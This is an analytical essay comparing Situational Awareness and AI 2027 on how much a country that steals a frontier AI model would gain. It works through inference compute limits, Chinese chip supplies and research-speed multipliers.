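The American shortage of electricity may be temporary too. Aschenbrenner estimates that about 1,200 new gas wells and $100 billion of power plants could supply a 100-gigawatt cluster, and he blames permits and climate commitments for the delay. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, power generation accounts for only about 7 percent of a datacentre's cost, so American companies could pay double for it and raise their total costs by only about 7 percent. Epoch AI argues in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* that a company could train one model across several smaller datacentres, each near a power plant with spare capacity, instead of at a single huge site.

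Later reporting supports Situational Awareness on electricity. Fortune (2025) reported that people in China no longer debated whether datacentres would have enough power, while American companies were struggling with the limits of the grid.

### How the two scenarios compare

| | Situational Awareness | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen model | An automated AI researcher | Agent-2, which triples research speed under human managers |
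| Date of theft | About 2028, on his slower timetable | February 2027 |
| China's compute | No figure, but China may outbuild the US | 10% of the world's in August 2027, against OpenBrain's 20% |
| China's pace after the theft | No figure, but perhaps faster than the US | Half of OpenBrain's |
| US lead without the theft | 1–2 years | About 6 months |
| US lead after the theft | 1–2 months, or none | 2 months |

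*AI 2027* is more convincing about the first months after a theft, when the thief can use only the chips it already has. Contrary to Aschenbrenner, it also assumes that China's share of the world's compute shrinks even while China builds. Aschenbrenner's account becomes more plausible if the intelligence explosion takes several years, because China then has time to build. It would also be right if experiment compute mattered much less than he thinks.

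Aschenbrenner points out that China might also move faster by taking less care. This doesn't happen in the race ending of *AI 2027*, because neither side slows down much. But if the United States paused for six months while China continued at half the normal US pace, China would make as much progress as the United States normally makes in three months, which would more than erase a two-month lead.

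### Objections to his dates, his race and his remedy

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the prediction of artificial general intelligence by 2027 rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. A later date would make the theft less urgent and give American companies longer to improve their security. It would also strengthen Aschenbrenner's argument about chips, because China would have more years to build before an automated researcher existed to steal.

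The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that when influential people describe AI as a contest for national survival, they make such a contest more likely. It draws on work by Nathan Sears, who concluded that states failed to remove the great threats of the twentieth century because they put national security before the security of humanity. This argument bears on how much harm a narrower lead would do, not on how fast a thief could do research. Aschenbrenner assumes that two countries separated by a small lead would race, and he considers a treaty fanciful because either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it. If he is wrong about that, losing most of a lead would leave more time for safety than he expects.

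Sources also disagree about how much his remedy would slow research. Aschenbrenner argues that strict security would be worth it even if it slowed American research by 10 percent, since the alternative is to let China steal everything. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* agrees that AI companies are far from able to keep out a state, but predicts that such security would slow research "a lot". Whether it is worth it depends on the size of the slowdown. At a steady pace, a 10 percent slowdown that lasts a year sets the leader back a little over a month. A slowdown of a third sets it back four months, which is as much as OpenBrain's lead shrinks after the theft of Agent-2.

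## How many copies of a stolen model the follower can run

A follower with stolen weights can run the same AI researcher as the leader, but fewer copies of it. In *AI 2027*, running AI researchers takes only a small part of a project's compute, so having fewer copies matters less than it might seem.

### The inference cap

Suppose that one copy of a model, thinking at human speed, uses an amount of compute *c*, and that a project sets aside an amount *C* for running copies. If it runs *N* copies at *s* times human speed, they use *N* × *s* × *c* in total. That cannot exceed *C*, so:

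*N* × *s* ≤ *C* / *c*

The cap applies to the number of copies multiplied by their speed, so a project can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. A project with enough chips for a million copies at human speed could instead run roughly 50,000 at 20 times human speed. Stealing a model changes what each copy can do but does not change *C*.

Forecasters disagree about human speed. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the *AI 2027* supplement on chips, puts it at about 10 words a second. Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 tokens a minute is at least six times slower, so he counts at least six times as many "people" for the same output. The choice of figure changes the estimated size of the AI workforce but not the ratio between leader and follower.

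### Why memory bandwidth matters so much

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, along with a record of the text so far, called the KV cache. This reading often takes longer than the arithmetic, so Dean measures the capacity to run models by memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. An H100's memory bandwidth is about 3.6 terabytes per second.

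A chip that serves 100 copies of the model together reads the weights once to produce 100 tokens, one for each copy. But each copy has its own KV cache, which takes up memory and adds to the data the chip must read.

Dean's example uses a model of 10 trillion parameters, his guess for the size of a frontier model in early 2027. The model runs on a hypothetical inference chip that the leading company designs for itself, with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes a second.

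1. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 5 terabytes.
2. Dean reserves 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, which leaves 11 for KV caches. If each copy is working with 20,000 tokens of text, the chip has room for 440 copies.
3. To produce one token for every copy, the chip reads the weights and all the caches, 16 terabytes in total.
4. It can do this 45 times a second, so each copy writes 45 tokens a second, between four and five times human speed.

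A thousand such chips would run 440,000 copies. The company could make each copy faster by spreading the model over ten chips and serving only ten copies on them. Each copy would then write about 1,350 tokens a second, but the thousand chips would run only 1,000 copies. Their total output would fall from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million, because so few copies share each reading of the weights. The value of *c* therefore rises steeply at very high speeds, and the formula works best for comparing two projects that run their copies at about the same speed.

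The example is too optimistic because it leaves out the arithmetic the chip has to do. A model does about two operations per parameter for each token, or 20 trillion operations for a model of this size. Running 440 copies at 45 tokens a second each would take about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Dean gives the chip the processing power of 100 H100s, which is barely enough even at its theoretical peak at 4-bit precision. Real systems fall far short of that peak. Epoch AI, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, assumed that OpenAI gets between 5 and 30 percent of peak performance when it runs its models.

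### Agent-3 on half the chips

In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2, but Kokotajlo and Lifland give the number of copies and their speed only for its successor, so Agent-3 stands in for the stolen model here. They estimate that OpenBrain can run about 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at 30 times human speed with 6 percent of its compute. A follower with half of OpenBrain's compute, and chips that run the model equally well, would have these options:

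| Project | Share of its compute used to run copies | Copies | Speed compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 6% | 200,000 | 30x |
| Follower | 6% | 100,000 | 30x |
| Follower | 6% | 200,000 | about 15x |
| Follower | 12% | 200,000 | 30x |

The follower can match OpenBrain's AI workforce by using 12 percent of its compute instead of 6.

Agent-3 is a reasonable substitute for Agent-2. Dean expects the leading company to keep training its large 2026 model in 2027 rather than do any new large pretraining runs, so the two models should be similar in size. If they differ, Agent-2 is probably smaller, since its stolen file is about three terabytes and Agent-3's is about ten at full precision. A smaller model would let the follower run more copies.

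The estimates of how many copies each side can run are less reliable than the ratio between them. On Dean's figures, 6 percent of OpenBrain's compute is about 400,000 H100e in early 2027. If those chips reached 5 to 30 percent of their peak performance, which is Epoch AI's range for 2025 chips, they could run between 13,000 and 80,000 copies at 30 times human speed, rather than 200,000. The follower could run between 7,000 and 40,000. Chips designed for inference might exceed Epoch AI's range.

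In the scenario, each superhuman coder is a system that uses about as much compute as eight copies of Agent-3, so the follower can run fewer coders than copies. Some of the models in each system may be smaller ones that do part of the task.

### Why the cap leaves the follower some room

Dean forecasts how a leading AI company divides its compute. He calls this forecast a best guess, and it assumes the scenario's fast progress.

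| Use of compute | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The share of compute used to run AI researchers stops growing at 6 percent, even as they take over the research. Dean reasons that by then the company has plenty of research labour, and that more copies would take chips away from the experiments they need. In late 2027 the company uses almost six times as much compute for experiments as for running the AI researchers who design them.

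A follower can therefore double its number of copies with a fairly small share of its compute, an extra 6 percent. Taking that from experiments would use about a sixth of their compute in late 2027, when they get 35 percent of the total. Earlier in the year, when experiments get 14 percent, it would use more than two fifths, so the follower would do better to take the chips from customers or training. Even with as many researchers as the leader, the follower would have at most half as much compute for their experiments.

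The cap would matter more if each AI researcher used much more compute. If the model in Dean's example had 20 trillion parameters instead of 10 trillion, its weights would fill 10 terabytes of the chip's memory and leave room for only 240 copies, even if their caches were no larger. If each copy worked with 100,000 tokens of text instead of 20,000, the chip could hold only 88 copies of the 10-trillion-parameter model. Newer models may store this text more compactly, but long reasoning still uses memory that could hold other copies.

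Models can also use more compute by making several attempts at a task. Agent-3 decides when to think longer, search through possible plans or take the best of several attempts. If the stolen model needed ten attempts at every task and five times as much text per attempt, the follower's 100,000 copies would do the work of about 2,000. Doubling the share of compute used to run them would then help much less than having more chips.

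Serving customers takes chips that could otherwise be used for research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between serving its products and doing research and training. Dean had expected customers to take 30 percent that year. In the scenario, OpenBrain reduces this demand by selling Agent-3-mini, a smaller model that needs less compute to run. A thief that keeps the stolen model for research doesn't have to serve it to customers, but may still need chips to serve its own products to millions of people.

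### What makes a stolen model harder to run

The analysis so far assumes that the follower's chips differ from the leader's only in number. In practice, they may also have less memory, be a mix of types and lack the software to run the model well.

Memory sets the minimum number of chips needed to run one copy. The weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a fairly small Chinese model, take up about 280 gigabytes, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)*, a manual by the software company Alauda. That is too much for a machine with eight 32-gigabyte chips, so Alauda ran the model on 16 larger Huawei chips in two machines. A 5-terabyte model would need at least 35 of Huawei's 144-gigabyte Ascend 950DT chips just to hold its weights. A large country can easily find 35 chips, but the chips have to exchange data for every token, so the model runs slower if the connections between them are slow.

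Mixed hardware makes this harder because when a model runs across several chips, the fast ones may have to wait for the slow ones. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found many versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 with different amounts of memory and processing power. Only some parts meet Huawei's target, so it combines weaker processors with weaker memory and sells them as lower grades. A project that collects whatever chips it can get has to adjust its software to each type.

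The H100-equivalent can also mislead, because it measures processing power rather than memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, published in September 2026, compares two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same processing power at 8-bit precision, about half an H100's. The 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes a second from memory, and the 950DT reads 4, slightly more than an H100. Both count as about half an H100e, but the 950DT should be far better at running a large model for many users.

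A stolen weights file also lacks the serving software, which divides the model among chips, groups requests into batches and manages the KV caches. Spies may have stolen some of this code too, as Chinese spies do in the scenario *AI 2027*, but code written for Nvidia chips would need a lot of rewriting to run well on Huawei's. Developers who adapted models to Huawei's chips had for years faced high barriers and slow returns, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times.

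### Whether a month is enough

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect Agent-2 to solve most of these problems in both training and inference for DeepCent within about a month. Recent experience partly supports this.

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, in April 2026. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) measured how well it ran on different chips over the following weeks. Most setups on recent Nvidia chips worked on the first day, and better software then raised the output of Nvidia's B200 by about 70 percent by early June. On AMD's MI355X the model was at first unusable, producing only one or two tokens a second for each user. Output there rose more than a hundredfold in 26 days as engineers replaced general-purpose code with code written for the chip and switched to a more compact form of the weights.

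A month can therefore be enough to make a useless system useful. But DeepSeek had published its model for everyone to run, and engineers at several companies worked on it. The AMD software still could not run V4 Pro across several machines, and a 5-terabyte model would probably have to run that way.

Errors can also go unnoticed. Nvidia's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, contained code that worked only with smaller DeepSeek models. Nvidia's engineers removed a check that had caught the mismatch. For more than a week, the program ran V4 Pro under its default settings without crashing but produced corrupted output. A thief without the original code could easily lose time to such a mistake, especially if it wasn't sure how well the stolen model should perform.

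Progress on Huawei's chips took longer. Shan and colleagues say DeepSeek designed V4 partly for those chips, and Huawei demonstrated the model on them the day it was released. DeepSeek published Huawei versions of several of its software tools on 30 September and the code that runs its live service on 1 December. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model now generates about 6,800 tokens a second on each 950DT, up from 2,469. The new rate is about 30 percent of what an Nvidia GB200 produces at the same response speed.

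The 950DT has half the GB200's memory bandwidth, so if bandwidth alone determined output, it should reach 50 percent of the GB200's output. By that measure, DeepSeek was getting about three fifths of the output the hardware allows, and reaching that level took months of work with Huawei's help. The figures are DeepSeek's own. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* that nobody had independently reproduced them and that the published code leaves out parts of the live system, including its KV cache system.

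A follower with Huawei chips may be able to run more copies than its processing power implies. By the same figures, a 950DT has only 17 percent of the GB200's processing power but produces 30 percent as many tokens. A follower with half the leader's H100e, all of it in 950DTs, would therefore produce almost 90 percent as many tokens as a leader that used only GB200s. The advantage would shrink if the leader built chips specially for inference, as OpenBrain does. A stolen American model would also probably suit Huawei's chips less well than V4.1 Flash does. Huawei planned to release the 950DT only in late 2026, so it makes up little of China's present stock.

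In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in running models but were struggling with the far more complex work of training them. DeepCent needs to do both because it has to keep improving its copy of Agent-2.

So a month is plausible for getting a stolen model to do useful work, but too short for learning to use Chinese chips almost as efficiently as American companies use theirs. But the real engineers did not have Agent-2. An AI system that could write and test this kind of code around the clock might be much faster, and none of the evidence from 2026 tests that directly.

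### China's chips in 2026

A Chinese project could avoid many of these difficulties by running the stolen model on Nvidia chips, and China has a lot of them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines evidence of chips leaving legal supply chains with evidence of their sale in China. Public allegations alone account for nearly 300,000 H100e. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected.

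The median is about a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's. China therefore had about 2 million H100e, or 9 percent of the world total, close to its 10 percent share in August 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives 2.7 million, including an estimate of the chips Chinese companies use through Western cloud services. A second count, based on how much compute China's AI services seem to need, gives 2.8 million, but its author says it involves more guesswork.

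Rented chips are the most uncertain part. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a possible range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. A thief would be reckless to upload stolen weights to an American company's datacentre, but it could move ordinary work there and free chips at home for the stolen model. In November 2026 the US government issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips remotely through datacentres abroad. The president of Tencent said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

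Legal chip exports to China grew in 2026 and then stopped. By 11 May, the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), though approval did not guarantee a sale. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200-generation chips to China in the three months to 25 October, but announced in November that it had stopped shipping them.

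China also restricts these imports, to encourage companies to buy domestic chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100 and a third more memory bandwidth. Letting them all in would add between a fifth and a third to the above estimates of China's compute. Beijing would have a good reason to do this if it had just stolen a frontier model.

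Huawei cannot quickly make up for the missing imports. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that the company lacked the capacity to meet demand even within China. Shan and Patel write that DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs.

For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Google DeepMind 1.58 million. All of China had slightly more compute than OpenAI. If a national project had controlled half of China's compute, OpenAI would have had about 1.7 times as much as the project, a somewhat smaller advantage than OpenBrain's. The gap has probably widened since, because OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before.

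### How many AI workers those chips could run

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers" on the 480,000 H100 equivalents it then used for inference. A digital worker does as much as a person would in an eight-hour day, but only on tasks that GPT-5 could do.

Epoch AI estimated that these chips produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, then converted the tokens into workers in two ways. If a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, the output equals the work of 80 million people. Based on how many tokens GPT-5 needs for software tasks that take people an hour, it equals the work of 2.4 to 24 million. The estimate is very uncertain, with a final range of 400,000 to 300 million.

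At the same rate, a Chinese project that used 6 percent of its million H100e to run a stolen GPT-5 would have about 875,000 workers. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range would give it 50,000, while all the frontier AI companies together employ only about 10,000 people. China therefore already has more than enough chips for a model like GPT-5.

The follower could run far fewer copies of a model as large as Agent-3. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters for each token, compared with 10 trillion for Agent-3. If the compute needed to run a model rises in proportion, the follower could run between 4,000 and 27,000 workers instead of 875,000. In *AI 2027* the follower can run many more because its compute has grown several times and running a model takes less compute. If a theft came before that growth, the number of copies could limit the follower almost as much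 as the shortage of chips for experiments.

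## How model quality and compute combine into research speed

A follower's research speed depends on how many copies of the model it can run, how good their work is, and how many chips are left for experiments. *AI 2027* expresses the quality of the AI labour as a multiplier, but has no formula for how much having fewer chips slows a project.

### Multipliers for four levels of ability

Kokotajlo and Lifland give a multiplier to each of four levels of AI ability. The scenario follows these values closely, although its first superhuman coder gets a multiplier of 4 instead of 5.

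| Level | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, 30 times as fast as the company's best coder | 5 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best AI researcher, 30 times as fast | 25 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, with twice as large a lead over the best researcher as the best has over the median | 250 | November 2027 |
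| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, with a similar lead over the best professionals | 2,000 | December 2027 |

A superhuman coder must also need so little compute that a company can run 30 times as many AI coders as it has human researchers on 5 percent of the company's total. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that this many coders, all as good as the best human, would make coding about a hundred times as fast, but the team would still have to wait for its experiments.

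The multiplier of 5 therefore comes mostly from using chips better. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how much each change would speed up research:

- Giving the most urgent project all the chips for a while: 1.5 to 3 times. In a human team, a project that got all the chips instead of a fifth would go only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would often sit idle while people wrote code. With a superhuman coder it would go about five times as fast.
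- Running smaller experiments, or choosing research that needs less compute: 1.2 to 2 times.
- Catching bugs before a run and stopping failed runs early: 1.2 to 2 times.
- Testing more in each experiment: 1.1 to 1.5 times.
- Using copies that all have the same blind spots: 0.8 to 1 times, a possible loss.

A follower that stole such a coder could make all these changes too, but would be making them with fewer chips.

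For a superhuman AI researcher, the same method gave a multiplier of 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was far too high and turned to surveys. They started with the company's existing researchers and changed one thing at a time.

1. Every researcher works 30 times as fast. The company has no more chips than before, so each researcher has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work. The authors estimate that this cuts progress per hour of work to 22 percent, so research goes about 7 times as fast, not 30.
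2. The company has 30 times as many researchers. They can plan experiments more carefully and learn more from them, which speeds up research another 3 times.
3. All of them are as good as the company's best, which adds a factor of 2.5. The authors had asked eight friends who work or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go with only the best people instead of only median ones. The median answer was 6.25, and the authors took its square root because a real company already has a mix.
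4. The researchers are nearly all copies of each other, so they miss the same things. This roughly halves the result, to 26.

A separate survey of five current or former employees of AI companies gave 24 after adjustments, and the authors settled on 25. In the first two steps, 900 times as much labour speeds up research by a factor of only 21. In the third step, better people speed it up by a further factor of 2.5 without extra labour or chips.

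The higher multipliers depend almost entirely on better judgement. In the same survey of eight friends, choosing better experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best human, so its multiplier is about ten times higher, or 250. The paper adds another factor of 8 for superintelligence, which it describes as a rough estimate. Both values extrapolate from eight people's answers to abilities far beyond any human's, so they are much less reliable than the value for a coder.

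### What fewer chips cost a follower

All these multipliers assume OpenBrain's staff and compute, even for other companies. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't say how to convert them into the speed of a project with fewer chips. But they say that AI systems are better than people at using large amounts of compute, which suggests that a follower would get less from a stolen model than the leader gets from the original.

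A simple formula can provide a rough conversion. If both projects have AI of the same quality:

follower's speed / leader's speed = (follower's compute / leader's compute)<sup>*b*</sup>

The exponent *b* measures how strongly research speed depends on compute. If *b* is 0, chips make no difference, and if *b* is 1, a project with half the chips goes half as fast. The compute penalty is the amount by which the follower's speed falls short of the leader's.

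| *b* | Speed with half the leader's compute | With a third | With a tenth | Compute needed to double a project's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 76% | 64% | 40% | 5.7 times as much |
| 0.5 | 71% | 58% | 32% | 4 times |
| 0.65 | 64% | 49% | 22% | 2.9 times |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 10% | 2 times |

The lowest value in the table comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland, who guess that frontier researchers with a tenth of their compute would work at 40 percent of their speed. They also use this guess to get the 22 percent in their calculation for a superhuman researcher. The evidence is thin. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate of 60 percent, which would make *b* about 0.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the figure because frontier research uses more compute than safety research does. The same six people thought ten times as much compute would make them only 1.18 times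 as fast, a much smaller effect than they expected from having a tenth as much.

The polls asked about people, whose number stays the same when chips become scarce. AI researchers run on the same supply of chips as their experiments, so a follower with fewer chips has less of both. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard economic formula that allows for this. It combines AI labour *L* and compute *K* into the pace of software progress *Y*:

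*Y* = (0.5 × *L*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + 0.5 × *K*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

The number *ρ* sets how easily one input can replace the other. In one of the essay's examples it is −0.2, so labour can only partly make up for a shortage of compute. If *K* is fixed at 1, no amount of labour can raise *Y* above 32. When labour and compute are equal, 1 percent more compute raises the pace by about 0.5 percent, so *b* starts at 0.5.

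Suppose the leader starts with *L* and *K* both equal to 1, and the follower has an equally good human staff but half the compute. Without AI, the follower works at 70 percent of the leader's speed. Then both get the same AI model. It multiplies the leader's labour by 100 and the follower's by 50, because the follower runs half as many copies. The leader's research becomes 6 times as fast as before and the follower's only 4.3 times, so the follower now works at 50 percent of the leader's speed. In the simple formula, *b* has risen from about 0.5 to 1.

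The compute penalty thus grows as AI takes over the work. The follower could reduce this penalty by running as many copies as the leader, which takes only a small part of its compute in *AI 2027*. The follower would then reach about 60 percent of the leader's speed, minus whatever it lost by taking chips from other work.

### What the theft is worth in chips

If the two projects' models differ in quality, the ratio of the projects' speeds must also include the ratio of the models' multipliers, measured as if both models worked with OpenBrain's resources.

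Just before the theft in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's multiplier is 3 and DeepCent's is about 1.5. If DeepCent has half the compute and *b* is 0.5, it works at 35 percent of OpenBrain's speed. With a copy of Agent-2 that runs equally well, it would work at 71 percent. To get the same gain without the theft, DeepCent would need four times as many chips, or twice OpenBrain's supply. If *b* were 1, DeepCent would need only twice as many chips, and the theft would raise its speed from 25 to 50 percent of OpenBrain's.

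The theft is therefore worth the most chips when research speed depends little on compute, which is also when a chip shortage harms the follower least. So *b* affects both how many chips the theft is worth and how much the shortage hurts.

### Testing 10x against 25x

In August 2027 of the scenario, DeepCent's AI gives a multiplier of 10 and OpenBrain's gives 25. If the stated two-to-one gap in compute were the only reason for DeepCent's lower multiplier, *b* would have to be about 1.3, and halving a project's chips would cut its research by more than half. This could happen if important experiments did not work at all below a certain size, but 1.3 is well above any estimate of *b* given here.

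DeepCent controls about 7.5 percent of the world's compute, out of China's 10 percent. Using DeepCent's share lowers the required *b* to 0.9, so chips alone could almost explain the difference if research depended very strongly on compute.

DeepCent's older model is a simpler explanation for the difference between its multiplier of 10 and OpenBrain's 25. *AI 2027* puts DeepCent two months behind, and OpenBrain's own multiplier was 10 two months earlier, in June. If multipliers measure the quality of each side's AI, this lag explains the whole difference, and having less compute would slow DeepCent further. With half of OpenBrain's compute, DeepCent would work at 28 percent of OpenBrain's speed if *b* is 0.5, or 20 percent if *b* is 1.

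The scenario instead has DeepCent moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it is short of chips. With a *b* of 0.5, that would require DeepCent's AI to be good enough to give OpenBrain a multiplier of almost 18. If OpenBrain's multiplier grew at a steady rate between June and August, it passed 18 about three weeks before it reached 25. DeepCent would then be about three weeks behind in AI quality rather than two months.

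Half the pace is thus a reasonable estimate for DeepCent with a model as good as OpenBrain's. It is probably too high for a project that has fewer chips and also a model two months older, in a period when two months raise the multiplier from 10 to 25.

### Coding, experiments and research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (Lifland, Kokotajlo et al., December 2025) replaces the fixed multipliers with an account of how a project does research. In this model, a project's coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments it runs, and its research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, determines how useful each one is. Lifland and his colleagues corrected some of the results in January 2026.

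Coding labour and experiment compute both have diminishing returns. By default, four times as much coding labour counts as only twice as much, because coders working in parallel get in each other's way or run out of separate tasks. Four times as much experiment compute counts as about 2.5 times as much. Labour and compute can partly replace each other, a little more easily than in the essay's example.

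These settings imply a compute penalty, although the model was not built to calculate one. A follower with the leader's AI but half the coding labour and half the experiment compute would complete experiments at 64 to 71 percent of the leader's rate, which puts *b* between 0.5 and 0.65. As coding becomes abundant, compute matters more and the rate moves towards 64 percent. The essay's formula gives 50 percent because it has no diminishing returns when labour and compute grow together. Whether the leader's extra chips bring diminishing returns is therefore one of the main factors in how far behind a thief remains.

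Unlike coding skill, research taste multiplies the value of every experiment, however few a project can run. In the model, a human researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. If a follower that had relied on median researchers stole an AI with the top researcher's taste, it would gain as much as it would from having 7.5 times the compute for experiments. A real project would gain less, because its best people already choose many of its experiments.

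A follower that is short of chips should therefore care more about a stolen model's research taste than about its coding. Agent-2 is a poor choice by that standard, since most of OpenBrain's scientists have better taste. It would give DeepCent a lot of coding labour, but DeepCent would soon lack the chips to run all the experiments it could code, and its own scientists would still have to choose which ones to run. A thief would not get OpenBrain's scientists, and *AI 2027* says that even in June, when OpenBrain has 250,000 copies of the better Agent-3, removing its human researchers would halve the company's pace.

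The model also lowers the value of stealing an AI before it can do all the coding. The forecast behind *AI 2027* treated labour as the only input to software progress. Adding experiment compute moved the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder back by about a year. Smaller estimated speedups from earlier AI moved it back another two, partly because of the correction for diminishing returns that Lifland described, and partly because the old method overestimated how much those systems would help. With Lifland's median settings and all the other changes, the predicted arrival is December 2031 instead of January 2027. Agent-2 is one of those earlier systems, so the threefold speedup it gives OpenBrain now looks too high, and so does DeepCent's gain from stealing it.

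The pace of research after full automation is less certain. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, improvements in taste lead to further improvements, fast enough to reach superintelligence within months. In others, progress slows until the project gets more compute. A thief with few chips could do well in the first case, but in the second it would soon need more chips.

Lifland mentions that a project with vast amounts of AI labour could get around the compute shortage by turning to research that needs thought and code more than experiments. The model leaves this out. A follower with few chips would have the most reason to do it, so its penalty could be smaller than the model implies. The AI Futures Project says that many of the model's settings are intuitive guesses, and Kokotajlo trusts the model less on the speed of an intelligence explosion than on the date when AI can do all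 the coding. For a follower with the same AI model as the leader, 0.5 to 0.65 is therefore a reasonable starting range for *b* rather than a measured one.

### The Amdahl's-law objection

Critics have objected that multipliers as high as 25 or 250 do not account for Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Under this rule, the part of a job that does not get faster limits how much faster the whole job can go. If AI cannot speed up a task that takes 10 percent of researchers' time, research as a whole can go at most ten times as fast.

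If the law applied strictly, even the superhuman coder's multiplier would be hard to reach. Speeding up coding a hundredfold makes research five times faster only if coding previously took about 81 percent of research time. If it took half, research would go just under twice as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the argument assumes researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. They imagine an AI that is worse than people at implementing experiments, which takes half of researchers' time, but far better at choosing them. Research could still go more than twice as fast, even with no speedup in implementation, because researchers would learn much more from each experiment. If an AI chooses experiments that are *N* times as valuable, progress is *N* times as fast, no matter how slow the other tasks are.

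This is a good answer only where better choices can make up for slow work. Developing a model also involves collecting data, designing tests and judging output on subjective tasks. Choosing better experiments will not, for example, help a project that cannot tell whether its model has become a better writer. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI-generated data to ease one of these bottlenecks, collecting data from people.

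Their reply also depends on research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, so it applies less strongly to Agent-2 than to the later models. Agent-2 could not choose much better experiments than DeepCent's own scientists do. It could still save compute by catching bugs and stopping failed runs, which Amdahl's law does not count either.

The effect of a theft depends on which research task remains slow. If the slow task is waiting for experiments, the follower waits longer than the leader because it has fewer chips. If the slow task is something people do, such as discussing results or rating a model's answers, it may take both projects equally long. A stolen model would then speed up research less, but having fewer chips would also slow the follower less.

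### What a stolen model would add today

A theft in 2026 would come at an earlier stage of AI development than the theft of Agent-2, one in which AI mostly helps human researchers. Its value would depend on how much the leading models already speed up research. Four frontier AI researchers surveyed in late 2024 gave a median estimate of 1.15 for this multiplier. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project thought AI was probably speeding up research, but it was unclear by how much. Kokotajlo wanted a good study every six months of how much AI speeds up coding, and said he would rather extrapolate from those studies than from the length of tasks AI can do.

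A gain in coding is easier to observe than a gain in research, but it can be misleading. In July 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, published a note on how much AI helps researchers at Anthropic. It uses an economic formula to convert the amount of code they produce into the value of their research:

*Y* = *q<sub>n</sub>*<sup>*β*</sup> × *q<sub>o</sub>*<sup>1−*β*</sup>

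Here *Y* is research output, *q<sub>n</sub>* is the amount of code, *q<sub>o</sub>* is the amount of other work, and *β* is the share of researchers' time that goes into coding. If the amount of other work stays the same, the formula gives these results:

| Increase in code | Research output if coding takes 35% of the time | If it takes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
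| 10 times | 2.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 5 times | 10 times |

With a coding share of 35 percent, a hundredfold increase in code makes research five times as productive. This matches Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier for a superhuman coder but doesn't confirm it, because the share was chosen here to produce that match. At the same share, a company would need about seven times as much code just to double its research productivity. METR also considers a more general formula, in which the gain would be smaller if extra code were a poor replacement for other work.

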